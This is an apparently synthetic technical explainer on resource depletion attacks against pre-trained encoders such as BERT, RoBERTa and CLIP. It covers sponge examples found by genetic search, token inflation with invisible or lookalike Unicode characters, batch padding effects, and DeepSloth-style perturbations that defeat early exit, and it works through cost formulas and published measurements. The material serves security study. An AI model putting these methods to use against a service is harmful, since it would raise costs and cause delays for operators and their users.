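# Resource depletion attacks on pre-trained encoders: slower pre-training and costlier inference

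## What is a resource depletion attack on an encoder?

An encoder is a neural network that turns data, such as a sentence or a photograph, into one or more vectors, which are lists of numbers that other programs can compare, search or classify. A resource depletion attack increases the computation, time or energy needed to train or run an encoder. Even if the vectors are still correct, the attack can raise electricity bills, cause delays or drain batteries.

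*10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes two ways to carry out a resource depletion attack on an encoder. An attacker can add poisoned data to the pre-training set so that pre-training takes longer, or give the pre-trained encoder inputs that take longer to process.

### Encoders and pre-training

The text encoder BERT splits a sentence such as "The parcel never arrived" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a vector for each token. A retailer could train a small classifier on such vectors to separate complaints from thank-you notes. Image encoders similarly turn a picture, such as a photograph of a dog, into a vector. A developer with a few labelled photographs can freeze the encoder, add one or more linear layers on top and train only those. CLIP, OpenAI's pair of image and text encoders, can classify a photograph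 without these labelled examples. The text encoder computes one vector for "A photo of a dog" and another for "A photo of a cat", and the program picks the one closer to the image's vector.

All this reuse rests on one large training run, which developers call pre-training. In contrastive learning, a common recipe for it, the network learns to give matching items similar vectors and other items dissimilar ones. SimCLR, the method that Jia and colleagues use as their illustration, draws $N$ unlabelled images at each step and makes two random variants of each, for instance by cropping and by distorting the colours. Write $z_i$ for the vector that variant $i$ gets after passing through the encoder and a further module, the projection head. If variants $i$ and $j$ come from the same image, the loss for the pair is

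$$\ell(i,j) = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in it. The loss falls as the two variants of one image get more similar vectors. It rises when variant $i$ lands close to a variant of some other image, because the sum in the denominator runs over all $2N-1$ other variants in the batch. Each image's loss therefore depends on what else happens to be in the batch, which matters once some of the batch comes from an attacker. CLIP's recipe pairs each image with its caption in place of a second variant, and OpenAI ran it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

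Masked prediction is another way to pre-train an encoder without labels. BERT's developers hid a random fraction of the tokens in each text and trained the network to predict them. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence follows another. This training takes a lot of computation. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche et al., 2025), a survey of attacks on the speed and energy use of neural networks, cites a BERT training run of 79 hours on 64 graphics processors, or about 5,000 processor-hours. Even for BERT, which is small by present standards, an attack that lengthened the run by a tenth would add about 500 processor-hours.

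Few individuals can afford such runs, so a large company usually pre-trains the encoder and shares it. It can offer an API, where customers send inputs to the company's servers and get vectors back, or it can publish the weights for download. With an API, the provider's servers do any extra computation an input requires, and an outsider can only send queries. With published weights, whoever runs the encoder does that computation, and the attacker can download and study the same weights. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the second situation as its threat model, with victim and attacker holding the same public encoder.

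### The 2021 chapter

Security researchers commonly sort threats by whether they attack confidentiality, integrity or availability. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) defines availability as an authorised party's ability to reach and use a system and its resources on demand. The chapter by Jia and colleagues, which uses "foundation model" and "encoder" interchangeably, covers ten problems. Six concern confidentiality, three concern integrity, and one, resource depletion, concerns availability.

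Jia and colleagues define a resource depletion attack as poisoning a training set, or perturbing an input, so that a model consumes more resources. They cite two earlier works on classifiers, then describe two ways the attack could apply to encoders. Since developers collect pre-training data from the internet, an attacker can upload poisoned data that lowers the convergence rate (the speed at which training approaches its final quality) and so lengthens pre-training. An attacker could also perturb inputs to lengthen the inference time of a deployed encoder. The chapter spends two paragraphs on the attack and presents both routes as possibilities, without testing either on an encoder. It offers no defense against this attack, although it discusses defenses against backdoors, poisoning and evasion a few pages earlier.

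The borrowed examples also support the inference route better than the pre-training route. One is Shumailov and colleagues' sponge examples, inputs crafted to raise the energy or time of one inference, and the other is a slowdown attack by Hong and colleagues. Both act on a finished model, and neither lengthens training. So in 2021 attacks similar to the inference route had already been measured, while this chapter offers only an argument for the pre-training route.

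*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021), a Stanford report, also names resource depletion as the danger to availability. Its security section, by Florian Tramèr, Rohith Kuditipudi and Xuechen Li, cites the same two works and adds a reason to worry about shared models in particular. A model that many applications build on is a single point of failure, so a problem at the provider affects all of them, and inputs that take a lot of computation could make a denial-of-service attack on the provider worse. A provider that found a defense could also protect every customer through the shared model. The section's paragraph on poisoned data covers what a model learns, such as insecure code, but not how long training takes.

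Slowed pre-training doesn't quite fit the category of availability attacks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an availability breakdown as interference with other people's timely and reliable access to a service, and notes that the effects typically appear at deployment. An encoder still in training has no users yet, so a longer run costs its developer money and delays the release but doesn't cause an outage.

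### The attacker

An attacker is defined by the stage they attack, the access they have, and their aim. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues use the same three variables to describe attackers of neural networks in general.

A resource depletion attack can waste resources during training or inference. Tampering at one stage can cause waste at another. For example, someone who interferes with training may want the finished encoder to use extra resources for as long as it stays in service.

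An attacker may have access to the encoder's training data, training code or weights, or may be able to query it. Anyone who can publish a web page has a little access to the data. A contractor who trains the encoder for someone else may have every kind of access, and an API customer can query the encoder. NIST lists six attacker capabilities, one of which (the "label limit") separates attackers who can change the labels of training examples from those who cannot. This distinction doesn't apply to pre-training on unlabelled images. In CLIP-style pre-training on image-caption pairs, the caption plays something like the role of a label, and an attacker who uploads a pair controls both the image and the caption.

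Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can only query it. Of the 19 inference-time attacks that Brachemi Meftah and colleagues tabulate, 16 appear only in a white-box form, though six of those also transfer to models that the attacker has not seen. NIST describes attacks on energy and latency as requiring only black-box access, but this is true of only some of them. Black-box search typically needs many queries, and the provider may charge for each. The search also slows down as it succeeds, because the model takes longer to respond to each better candidate. The white-box assumption is realistic for encoders with public weights, so white-box results are more relevant to them than to a closed service.

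The attacker may want to cause delay, expense or battery drain, and the aim affects how well they have to hide. An attacker who wants an immediate outage can send inputs that look like garbage, but one who wants to run up a bill over months needs inputs that pass inspection, which usually makes the attack less effective.

### Measures of cost

Each aim has a natural unit, and training needs one more.

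| Measure | What it counts | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | Floating-point operations for one input or one run | Leaves out memory traffic |
| Latency | Time from sending an input to getting the result | Includes network and server delays |
| Energy | Electrical energy for one input or one run | Depends on the hardware |
| Training steps | Updates of the weights before the run ends | Depends on the rule that ends the run |

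FLOPs here means the number of floating-point operations, though the abbreviation often means operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed. Some experiments report epochs, or full passes through the training data, instead of steps.

The amplification factor puts an attack into a single number:

$$A = \frac{\text{cost under attack}}{\text{normal cost}}$$

One can compute an amplification factor for any row of the table, so it means little unless the reader knows which quantity was measured. For training, both runs must also use the same stopping rule. Many papers instead report percentage increases, which are easy to convert incorrectly. For example, a 150% increase in latency is an amplification factor of 2.5.

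A different score appears in work on models that save computation by skipping part of it. There "attack success" is the share of the savings that the attack cancels:

$$\frac{\text{FLOPs}_{\text{attack}} - \text{FLOPs}_{\min}}{\text{FLOPs}_{\max} - \text{FLOPs}_{\min}}$$

Suppose an efficient encoder needs 7 billion operations for an ordinary image and the full version needs 10 billion. An attack that restores every skipped operation scores 100%, but its amplification factor is only about 1.4.

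FLOPs, latency and energy can disagree because each covers something the others leave out. Suppose a request spends 5 milliseconds in the encoder and 45 in the network and the server's other software. If an attack triples the encoder's operations and running time, total latency rises only from 50 to 60 milliseconds, a factor of 1.2. Latency can also grow more than FLOPs. In spiking networks, which pass discrete pulses between units, Krithivasan and colleagues found that fetching weights and unit states from memory dominated latency, and an operation count leaves those fetches out. Energy depends on the chip. Some chips skip multiplications by zero, so two inputs with the same nominal FLOPs can draw different amounts of power, while chips without that feature do the same work for both. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues warn that network delay and the host's response time can bias latency figures,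 and that energy readings need tight control of the test environment. An operation count is the easiest figure to reproduce on another machine, but it is the least directly related to what the operator pays.

### Neighbouring attacks

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* uses "resource depletion attack" in a different sense, to mean a flood of dummy requests, possibly including sponge examples, that leaves no capacity for normal users. In a flood without sponge examples, each request takes the usual amount of computation, so the amplification factor per input is 1 and the attacker relies on volume. The attack that Jia and colleagues describe increases the computation needed for a single input or training run. If an attacker combines the two, their effects multiply. A thousand requests with an amplification factor of 3 load the server like three thousand ordinary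 ones, but they count as only a thousand toward a limit on the number of requests.

Poisoning that ruins accuracy is also classed as an attack on availability. Jia and colleagues classify it this way because nobody will use an encoder that does not work, and the NIST taxonomy calls it "availability poisoning". NIST points out that developers can usually detect such poisoning from standard performance metrics because accuracy drops visibly. An attack that only increases resource use does not lower accuracy, so developers have to monitor running time or resource use to detect it.

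Resource depletion attacks are most similar to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make a model produce the wrong output. Lei and colleagues look for a perturbation $\delta$, no larger than a bound $\epsilon$, that makes the encoder's vector for $x+\delta$ nearly equal to its vector for an image the attacker chooses. A resource depletion attack keeps the bound but looks for a perturbation that makes the encoder use as much computation as possible to process $x+\delta$. This can work only if the amount of computation varies with the input, which is not guaranteed.

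Generative language models write their output token by token, and the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) calls prolonging that output the most direct way to drain resources. An encoder has no such generation to prolong, because it returns its vectors and stops. Large increases in resource use from attacks on chatbots or translation systems are therefore very weak evidence about attacks on encoders.

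Research on the robustness of pre-trained encoders has mostly focused on wrong outputs, and two papers from 2026 are examples. The attack paper by Lei and colleagues tests encoders from ten pre-training methods. It measures the accuracy that remains under attack and the "targeted fooling rate", the share of altered images that end up in the attacker's chosen class, which reaches 100% in some settings. The earlier attacks in its comparison also aim at wrong predictions. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) tests a defense on eleven pre-training methods and six datasets, measuring accuracy on clean and attacked images. It lists "resource efficiency" among its goals, but this refers to the data and tuning the defense requires. The defense replaces one encoder with three, two hardened against attack and one trained on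 clean local data. If all three are as large as the original and each processes every input, encoding an image takes about three times as much computation, even without an attack.

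## When does an encoder's cost depend on its input?

Many encoders do the same amount of work on every input. For example, an image encoder may first scale every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. Each layer then multiplies the numbers it receives by a fixed matrix of weights. Multiplying a list of 768 numbers by a 768-by-768 matrix takes 589,824 multiplications, whatever the picture shows. Engineers call a network dense if it carries out all of these multiplications. An attacker who can change only the pixels cannot change a dense network's operation count, so the amplification factor in FLOPs is exactly 1.

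*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) describes the operation count of a dense network as "essentially input-independent". It mentions an earlier project, *Phantom Sponges*, that tried to increase the computation in an object detector's forward pass with one reusable perturbation. That failed, and the project attacked the detector's post-processing instead. In spiking networks, however, the operation count grows with the number of pulses, and Raptis and Stratigopoulos raised it by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 without enlarging the input.

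An encoder's compute and energy use most often vary with the length of its input, since text encoders and some image encoders accept inputs of different lengths. Encoders with early exit or token pruning can also do different amounts of work on inputs of the same size, and some hardware uses less energy when processing zeros.

### Cost and length

A transformer layer holds one vector for each token. Let $n$ be the number of tokens and $d$ the width, meaning the number of entries in each vector. Multiplying an $n \times a$ matrix by an $a \times b$ matrix takes about $2nab$ FLOPs, since each multiplication comes with an addition. A standard layer has these steps:

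| Step | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Compute a query, a key and a value for each token (three $d \times d$ matrices) | $6nd^2$ |
| Compare every query with every key | $2n^2d$ |
| Mix the values according to the comparisons | $2n^2d$ |
| Project the result (one $d \times d$ matrix) | $2nd^2$ |
| Feed-forward block: widen each vector to $4d$, then shrink it back to $d$ | $16nd^2$ |

The sum is

$$C_{\text{layer}} \approx 24nd^2 + 4n^2d$$

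This leaves out normalisation and a few other small steps. The coefficients are different for layers with a different feed-forward width or with attention that covers only nearby tokens.

The first term is linear in the number of tokens because most of the layer treats each token separately. The second is quadratic because attention compares every token with every other. For an encoder with 12 layers and a width of 768, the dimensions of the smaller version of BERT, the formula gives:

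| Tokens | Linear part (GFLOPs) | Quadratic part (GFLOPs) | Total (GFLOPs) | Multiple of the 32-token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5.4 | 0.04 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 512 | 87 | 9.7 | 97 | 18 |
| 8,192 | 1,392 | 2,474 | about 3,900 | 706 |

A GFLOP is a billion operations. Increasing the input from 32 to 512 tokens multiplies its length by 16 and the number of operations by 18, so growth is almost linear over this range. Increasing it from 512 to 8,192 tokens multiplies the length by 16 again but the number of operations by 40.

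The two terms are equal when $24nd^2 = 4n^2d$, which gives $n = 6d$, or 4,608 tokens at a width of 768. If an attack turns an input of $n$ tokens into one of $kn$ tokens, the amplification factor is

$$A = k \cdot \frac{6d + kn}{6d + n}$$

which always lies between $k$ and $k^2$. Quadrupling a 32-token sentence gives a factor of 4.1, and quadrupling a 2,048-token document gives 7.7. So for short texts, the attacker gets about as much extra computation as extra tokens, and the quadratic term only matters for encoders that accept long documents.

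### How an input gains tokens

The easiest way to add tokens is to send more text. This is hardly an attack, because the service can measure the length and charge for it. An attacker gains more by adding tokens that the service doesn't count, for instance when it sets limits or bills by character or by request.

Most tokenizers have a fixed vocabulary of common words and word pieces, so a familiar word becomes one token and an unfamiliar word becomes several. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with three 16-character strings: "Athazagoraphobia" takes 4 tokens, the misspelling "Athazagoraphpbia" takes 7, and "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/" takes 16. Older tokenizers replaced any unknown word with a single "unknown" token, so a misspelling could reduce output quality but not add tokens in this way. Word pieces handle misspellings better, but the extra tokens increase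 the encoder's computation.

Text in a rare script has a similar effect without any attacker. A tokenizer that learned its vocabulary mostly from English will usually split a sentence in a less common script into many more tokens than a comparable English sentence. Some tokenizers fall back on single bytes when they have no better match. UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, stores each character in one to four bytes, so one unfamiliar character can become as many as four tokens.

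The attacker can also hide the extra characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters with no width, such as the zero-width space. *Fall of Giants* (2021) identifies 24 characters that an attacker could use and notes that a sentence can hold any number of them without looking different. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues put 1,000 invisible characters in the title of their paper *Bad Characters* (2021). If the visible title takes about 10 tokens and the tokenizer gives each invisible character its own token, the 12-layer encoder would need about 209 GFLOPs for the title instead of 1.7, or about 120 times as many.

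Whether invisible characters increase an encoder's computation depends on the tokenizer. Boucher and colleagues found that these characters had no effect on the predictions of three of the classifiers they tested, including one built on BERT and one on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They suggest that the tokenizers ignored the characters or that the training data already contained them. If a tokenizer drops the characters, they add no tokens, so the encoder does no extra computation.

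Lookalike characters are harder to filter. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same on most screens, but a tokenizer that encodes "paypal" as one or two tokens may need more once one letter is Cyrillic. The number of characters stays the same, so a character limit will not catch the substitution.

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, so larger images produce more tokens. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-by-224 image gives 196 tokens, and the 12-layer encoder needs about 35 GFLOPs to process it. If the encoder accepted images at their original size, a 1,024-by-1,024 image would give 4,096 tokens and need about 1,300 GFLOPs, or 38 times as much. Even a plain white image of that size would need this much compute, and it compresses to a few kilobytes, so a limit on file size would not help much.

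In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues thought attacks that vary image size were mostly theoretical, because very few vision networks handled inputs of varying size. Preprocessing usually cropped or scaled every image to one size. Some newer encoders accept variable resolution, and for them the maximum resolution matters as much as the maximum text length.

### The cost ceiling

The cost ceiling is the most compute that one input can require, given the encoder's design and the service's limits. For a dense encoder, it is the compute required for the longest input it accepts. If an encoder scales every picture to the same size, its ceiling equals the compute it normally uses. The 12-layer text encoder has a ceiling of 97 GFLOPs if the service cuts texts off at 512 tokens and about 3,900 GFLOPs if it accepts 8,192 tokens.

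With a limit of 512 tokens, the title with 1,000 invisible characters would take 97 GFLOPs rather than 209, and the factor would fall from about 120 to 57. No tokenizer trick or search method can make a single run of a dense encoder exceed that limit.

The amplification factor at the 512-token ceiling depends heavily on the length of a normal input. It is 18 relative to a typical 32-token query, but only about 1.3 relative to a typical 400-token document. A search engine that encodes short queries is therefore more vulnerable to token inflation than an archive that encodes long articles, even if both use the same encoder.

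A maximum-length input also takes no more computation than a legitimate document of the same length. If the service already has capacity for full-length documents from every user, an attacker can't exceed that capacity with a single request. The risk is greater where the service plans its capacity around the average. Shumailov and colleagues make this point about hardware in general, where designers optimise for average performance and an attacker exploits the gap between the average and the worst case.

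### Padding

The formula gives the computation needed for one input on its own. Servers usually process inputs in batches, where one long input can increase the computation needed for the others.

A graphics processor works most easily on rectangular blocks of numbers, so a simple program adds filler tokens to make every text in a batch as long as the longest one. A mask prevents the filler from changing the results, but the processor still does most of the arithmetic for the filler tokens.

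Suppose a batch has 32 requests of 32 tokens each. The 12-layer encoder needs about 175 GFLOPs to process them. An attacker then replaces one with a 512-token request, which needs 97 GFLOPs by itself. Processed separately, the 32 requests would now need about 266 GFLOPs. Padding makes all of them 512 tokens long and raises the total to about 3,090 GFLOPs, of which more than 2,800 are wasted.

Packing avoids most of this. The program joins the requests into one sequence and restricts attention so that each token interacts only with tokens from the same request. The example then has 1,504 real tokens and no filler. If the software skips the blocked comparisons, the batch takes 266 GFLOPs, the same as processing the requests separately. If it computes them and discards the results, the batch takes about 339 GFLOPs. Either way, the long request still uses more computation than a short one, but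 the short requests are no longer padded to match its length.

With padding, one input can therefore cause more computation than the ceiling for a single input. Its own computation stays within the ceiling, but it can also raise the computation for other inputs in its batch to that ceiling. Shumailov and colleagues ran one input at a time and left attacks that exploit interactions between inputs to future work, so their measurements do not include this effect.

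### What Shumailov and colleagues measured

*Sponge Examples* examines whether inputs of the same size can differ much in the energy and time needed to process them. For text, size means length before tokenization, so an attack can still change the number of tokens. Shumailov and colleagues used two methods to search for inputs that take a lot of energy or time.

The first was a genetic algorithm, which improves a pool of candidates by selection and random change. It starts with random inputs, measures the resources each one uses and keeps the tenth that use the most. For text, it then joins the left part of one survivor to the right part of another, sometimes swaps the two parts, and changes some words at random. For images, it mixes the pixels of two survivors and changes a few. A white-box attacker can estimate resource use from the network's operations, while a black-box attacker can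 measure the response time or the energy. The text search soon began inserting backslashes, which break words into more tokens. In most searches, resource use levelled off within 100 rounds.

The second search used gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's internal values. It looked for images that minimise

$$-\sum_{l} \lVert a_l \rVert_2$$

where $a_l$ is the list of values that layer $l$ produces. Larger values at every layer tend to mean fewer zeros, and so less work for the hardware to skip. Shumailov and colleagues used this search only on images, because text changes in whole characters and gives no smooth path to follow.

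For text, they tested several translators and RoBERTa, an encoder closely related to BERT, which they ran on language-understanding tasks. They measured energy and time on a graphics processor (GPU) and estimated energy on a simulated chip that skips zeros. The table gives some of the amplification factors relative to natural text of the same size.

| Task | Network | Input size | Random text, GPU energy | Sponge, GPU energy | Sponge, simulated chip energy | Sponge, GPU time |
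|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | RoBERTa | 50 | 1.86 | 2.06 | 1.53 | 1.27 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | RoBERTa | 50 | 1.95 | 2.16 | 1.51 | 1.30 |
| WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | RoBERTa | 50 | 13.50 | 26.64 | 14.22 | 20.56 |
| English–French, 2014 data | Translator | 15 | 2.72 | 4.32 | 4.74 | 3.89 |
| English–German, 2018 data | Translator | 15 | 1.36 | 30.81 | 30.55 | 26.49 |
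| English–Russian, 2019 data | Translator | 15 | 2.76 | 26.43 | 25.26 | 22.85 |

The first two rows are the best evidence about token inflation on an encoder. At size 50, the attack roughly doubled energy use and increased the time by about 30%. At size 15, the sponge examples for CoLA used 11% more energy than natural text and took no longer.

These factors are smaller than the growth in tokens might suggest. If a natural 50-character sentence takes about 12 tokens and a sponge takes 50, the operation count rises about fourfold. But an encoder also does work that doesn't grow with the text, such as fetching its weights from memory. In the simulation, fetching one number from memory used 1,950 picojoules and one multiplication used 3.7, so fetching a weight took as much energy as about 500 multiplications. Natural CoLA sentences of size 15, 30 and 50 needed almost the same simulated energy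 (505, 509 and 511 millijoules). The formula for FLOPs can therefore overstate the effect on the electricity bill for short texts. The fixed work matters less for longer texts or large batches.

Random text did nearly as well as the genetic search on CoLA and MNLI. An attacker who only wants to slow an encoder down hardly needs to search, because any jumble of characters splits into many tokens. However, anyone who looked at the text would easily see that it was gibberish.

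The WSC result is much harder to explain by token inflation. The kind of encoder and the input size are the same as in the first two rows, but the factor is more than ten times as large. Shumailov and colleagues attribute the slowdowns mainly to longer token sequences and, in translators, to longer outputs. RoBERTa has no output to lengthen, and a single pass over 50 ordinary characters could not produce a 26-fold increase in energy. The program may have run the encoder more than once. The task is to choose the noun that a pronoun refers to, and a program could do that by scoring each candidate noun with a separate copy of the sentence. An input with more candidates would then require more computation. If so, the vulnerability was in the program around the encoder, and the ceiling for one pass is a poor guide to the energy used by one request.

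The search made a much bigger difference in the translators. Random text raised the energy of the 2018 English–German system by only 36%, while the sponge examples raised it about 31-fold. A translator's encoder reads the source sentence, and its decoder writes the translation one token at a time. The search can find rare inputs that make the decoder write for a very long time. Sponge examples also worked on translators they were not made for, but the increase was only 1.6- to 3.3-fold.

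*An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024), which presents an attack on text generators, claims that earlier attacks of this kind on language models, including the one discussed here, work only on encoder-decoder networks. The RoBERTa results contradict this claim if doubling energy use counts as an attack, but support it if the standard is the 30-fold increase seen in translators.

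The attack had little effect on image classifiers. Across seven of them, Shumailov and colleagues report a 1–3% increase in simulated energy over natural pictures, which was too small to observe reliably on a GPU. The classifiers had a fixed input size, so the attack could only reduce the savings from zeros. On natural pictures, a chip with these savings used 71–87% of the energy of a chip without them, so cancelling them all would have raised energy use by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.4. An attacker might not need altered pictures, since natural pictures of some subjects, such as greenhouses and howler monkeys, consistently produced fewer zeros than others.

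### The Azure translation test

The most frequently repeated number from *Sponge Examples* comes from a test on Microsoft's Azure translation service. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues report in their survey that the attack increased response time by a factor of 6,000. In the original paper, this number is a maximum. The slowest responses took about 6 seconds, compared with an average of 1 millisecond for natural text.

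Shumailov and colleagues knew nothing about the system behind the service. They fixed the input at 50 characters, kept a pool of 500 candidates and ran the genetic search for 50 rounds, scoring candidates by response time. They repeated the search four times, and each run found inputs that produced very slow responses. Their experiments and tests took around 200,000 queries.

The one-millisecond baseline is suspiciously fast for a neural translator. On the researchers' own GPU, the English–French system took about 50 milliseconds to translate a natural sentence. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that Azure cached results, because slow inputs became fast when they sent them again. If caching also sped up the natural sentences, the baseline was too low and the slowdown factor too high. Six seconds for a 50-character text is still a severe slowdown on any reasonable baseline.

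More importantly for encoders, the translations ran to thousands of characters. The encoder's share of the 6 seconds is unknown because Microsoft did not publish the design, but the formula can roughly bound it. If the service ran an ordinary dense encoder once per request, 50 characters could produce at most about 50 tokens, or 200 if every character became four tokens. The encoder would then do roughly 4 to 17 times as much work as for a natural sentence of 12 tokens. The rest of the increase would have to come from the decoder, the service's other software or the baseline.

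Later attacks on translators make the decoder's role even clearer. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes an attack that increased the response time of three translators by 85% to 3,153% on an ordinary processor by changing a single character or token. Changing one character can add only a few tokens to the encoder's input, so the encoder's work barely changes, but the decoder may write a far longer translation.

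### Slower text that looks the same

Most sponge examples look garbled, but Boucher and colleagues asked whether text that looks normal to a human reader could also slow a system down. They used four kinds of change: invisible characters, lookalike characters, control characters that reverse the display order, and extra letters followed by a backspace.

They tested the slowdown on one system, an English–French translator published by Facebook. For each of 500 sentences, they searched for the placement of up to five changes that made the translation take longest. The search kept 32 candidates and ran for at most 10 rounds, without access to the translator's weights. They summarize the results as a slowdown of at least a factor of two, and acknowledge that Shumailov and colleagues achieved a larger one with visible nonsense.

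The reordering attack caused the largest slowdown, perhaps partly because it added the most characters. Each reordering added ten characters, each backspace trick added two, and each invisible character added one, while a lookalike replaced an existing character. Five reorderings add 50 characters. If each added character became a token, a 30-token sentence would grow to 80 tokens and the encoder would perform about 2.7 times as many operations. The test timed the whole translator, so the encoder's share of the slowdown is again unknown.

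The attack is also slow to prepare. Each sentence took 420 seconds on average to find, far longer than the translation it slowed down. An attacker would have to reuse the same sentence many times before the total delay exceeded the search time, and a service that stores earlier results could answer the repeats with almost no computation. Inserting invisible characters without any search takes much less work. If the encoder's tokenizer keeps them, their positions need no tuning, because the added computation depends on how many there are and very little on where they go.

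Boucher and colleagues also attacked text classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, but for these classifiers they measured only wrong predictions. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* treats *Bad Characters* mainly as an attack on correctness, and says only that its hidden characters could "plausibly" be used for attacks on speed.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A search found no measurements from 2025 or 2026 on text-embedding models, the encoders that turn sentences or documents into vectors for search. Recent work on response time mostly concerns systems that generate text. *VidDoS* (2026), for example, attacks language models that take video as input, and describes earlier research in which altered images make a model produce more text. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) finds that most attacks aimed at the model itself work poorly against real serving software,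 but it studies text generators, whose servers schedule work differently from an encoder's.

The RoBERTa results from 2020 are therefore still the closest measurements for text encoders, and they cover only short inputs processed one at a time. Encoders that accept 8,192 tokens leave far more room for token inflation. However, the factor of 706 between a 32-token and an 8,192-token input and the factor of 38 for large images are calculated from the formula rather than measured. A measurement on a real service would have to account for its tokenizer, input size limits and batching.

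## Can an input stop an encoder from skipping work?

Early exit and token pruning let an encoder do less work on inputs that look easy. An attacker can alter an image or a sentence so that it no longer looks easy, and the encoder then does the work it would have skipped. Researchers have demonstrated this repeatedly since 2020, but almost always on classifiers. The amplification factors for transformers mostly lie between 1.2 and 2.6.

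### How early exit works

Suppose a developer uses a 12-layer text encoder to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The developer attaches a small classifier, called an exit, to each layer and trains the exits on labelled reviews. When a review arrives, the program runs the first layer and then the first exit, which gives a probability for each class. If these probabilities pass a stopping test, the program returns the answer and skips the other 11 layers. If not, it runs the second layer and its exit, then tests again. The exits add little work. A simple one that turns 768 numbers into two scores takes about 3,000 operations, while a layer takes hundreds of millions even for a short text.

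One common test uses confidence. The program stops once the most likely class reaches a threshold, say 90%. If the exits put the probability of "positive" at 58%, 71%, 84% and then 93%, the program stops after four layers. Some designs use entropy instead:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely, so the program stops once it falls below a threshold.

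The other common test, patience, uses only the class each exit predicts, not the probabilities. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency*, describe it as a counter that increases by one when two consecutive exits agree and resets to zero when they disagree. Suppose the program stops when the counter reaches 3, and the exits predict negative, positive, positive, positive, positive. The counter values are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, so the program stops after five layers.

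### The limit on restored work

An attack on either design can only restore work that the design would have skipped. Let $C$ be the number of operations in the full network and $s$ the share that the design saves on a normal input. The normal input takes $(1-s)C$ operations and the attacked one takes at most $C$, so

$$A \le \frac{1}{1-s}$$

If the design saves 60%, the amplification factor is at most 2.5. If it saves 20%, the factor is at most 1.25. An attack that recovers only a share $r$ of the savings gives

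$$A = 1 + r\,\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Here $r$ is the "attack success" score defined earlier.

The amount of extra work an attacker can cause depends on the input. A review that normally exits after the first of 12 layers could take 12 times as much work, while one that already needs all 12 can't be made to use more layers. An attacker who can choose which inputs to alter would therefore slow the encoder most by choosing the easy ones. Adding tokens to the text would multiply the effect, but the total work still couldn't exceed that of running the full network on the longer text.

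This limit counts only the network's own operations. The software that decides what to skip also uses time and energy, and in one experiment described below it used enough to push the total over the limit.

### DeepSloth and early exit in image classifiers

The first attacks targeted convolutional networks, an older kind of image network. ILFO, from 2020, altered individual images to attack two networks that skip part of their computation. GradAuto later attacked networks that vary in both depth and width. *SlowFormer*, by Navaneet, Koohpayegani and colleagues, describes both attacks.

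Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, attacked early exit with a method they called DeepSloth. They first tried ordinary adversarial examples, which didn't slow the network down. Such examples make the exits produce wrong predictions with high confidence, and high confidence stops the computation whether or not the prediction is right. In one test, a standard attack made the network skip more work than usual.

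DeepSloth instead tries to make every exit unsure. It looks for a perturbation $v$, with no pixel changing by more than 0.03, that minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F_i(x+v),\,u\big)$$

where $F_i$ is the prediction of exit $i$, $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two match. A uniform prediction has the lowest possible confidence and the highest possible entropy, so it fails both versions of the confidence test. The search takes repeated small steps along the gradient.

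Hong and colleagues tested three versions of the attack. The per-sample version makes a new perturbation for each picture, the class-universal version makes one for each class, and the universal version makes one for all pictures. They measured "efficacy", the area under a curve that shows how many inputs have exited by each fraction of the full computation. Apart from a small approximation error, this area is the average share of work that the network skips, so it can be converted into an amplification factor. The table gives the converted figures for the stricter of their two accuracy settings.

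| Classifier | Pictures | Work normally skipped | Factor, per-sample | Factor, class-universal | Factor, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 77% | 4.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| MobileNet | CIFAR-10 | 83% | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| MSDNet | CIFAR-10 | 89% | 8.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| VGG-16 | Tiny ImageNet | 39% | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| MobileNet | Tiny ImageNet | 42% | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| MSDNet | Tiny ImageNet | 64% | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

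The per-sample attack removed nearly all the savings in every row. The factors differ so much because the networks skip far more work on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, than on the harder Tiny ImageNet.

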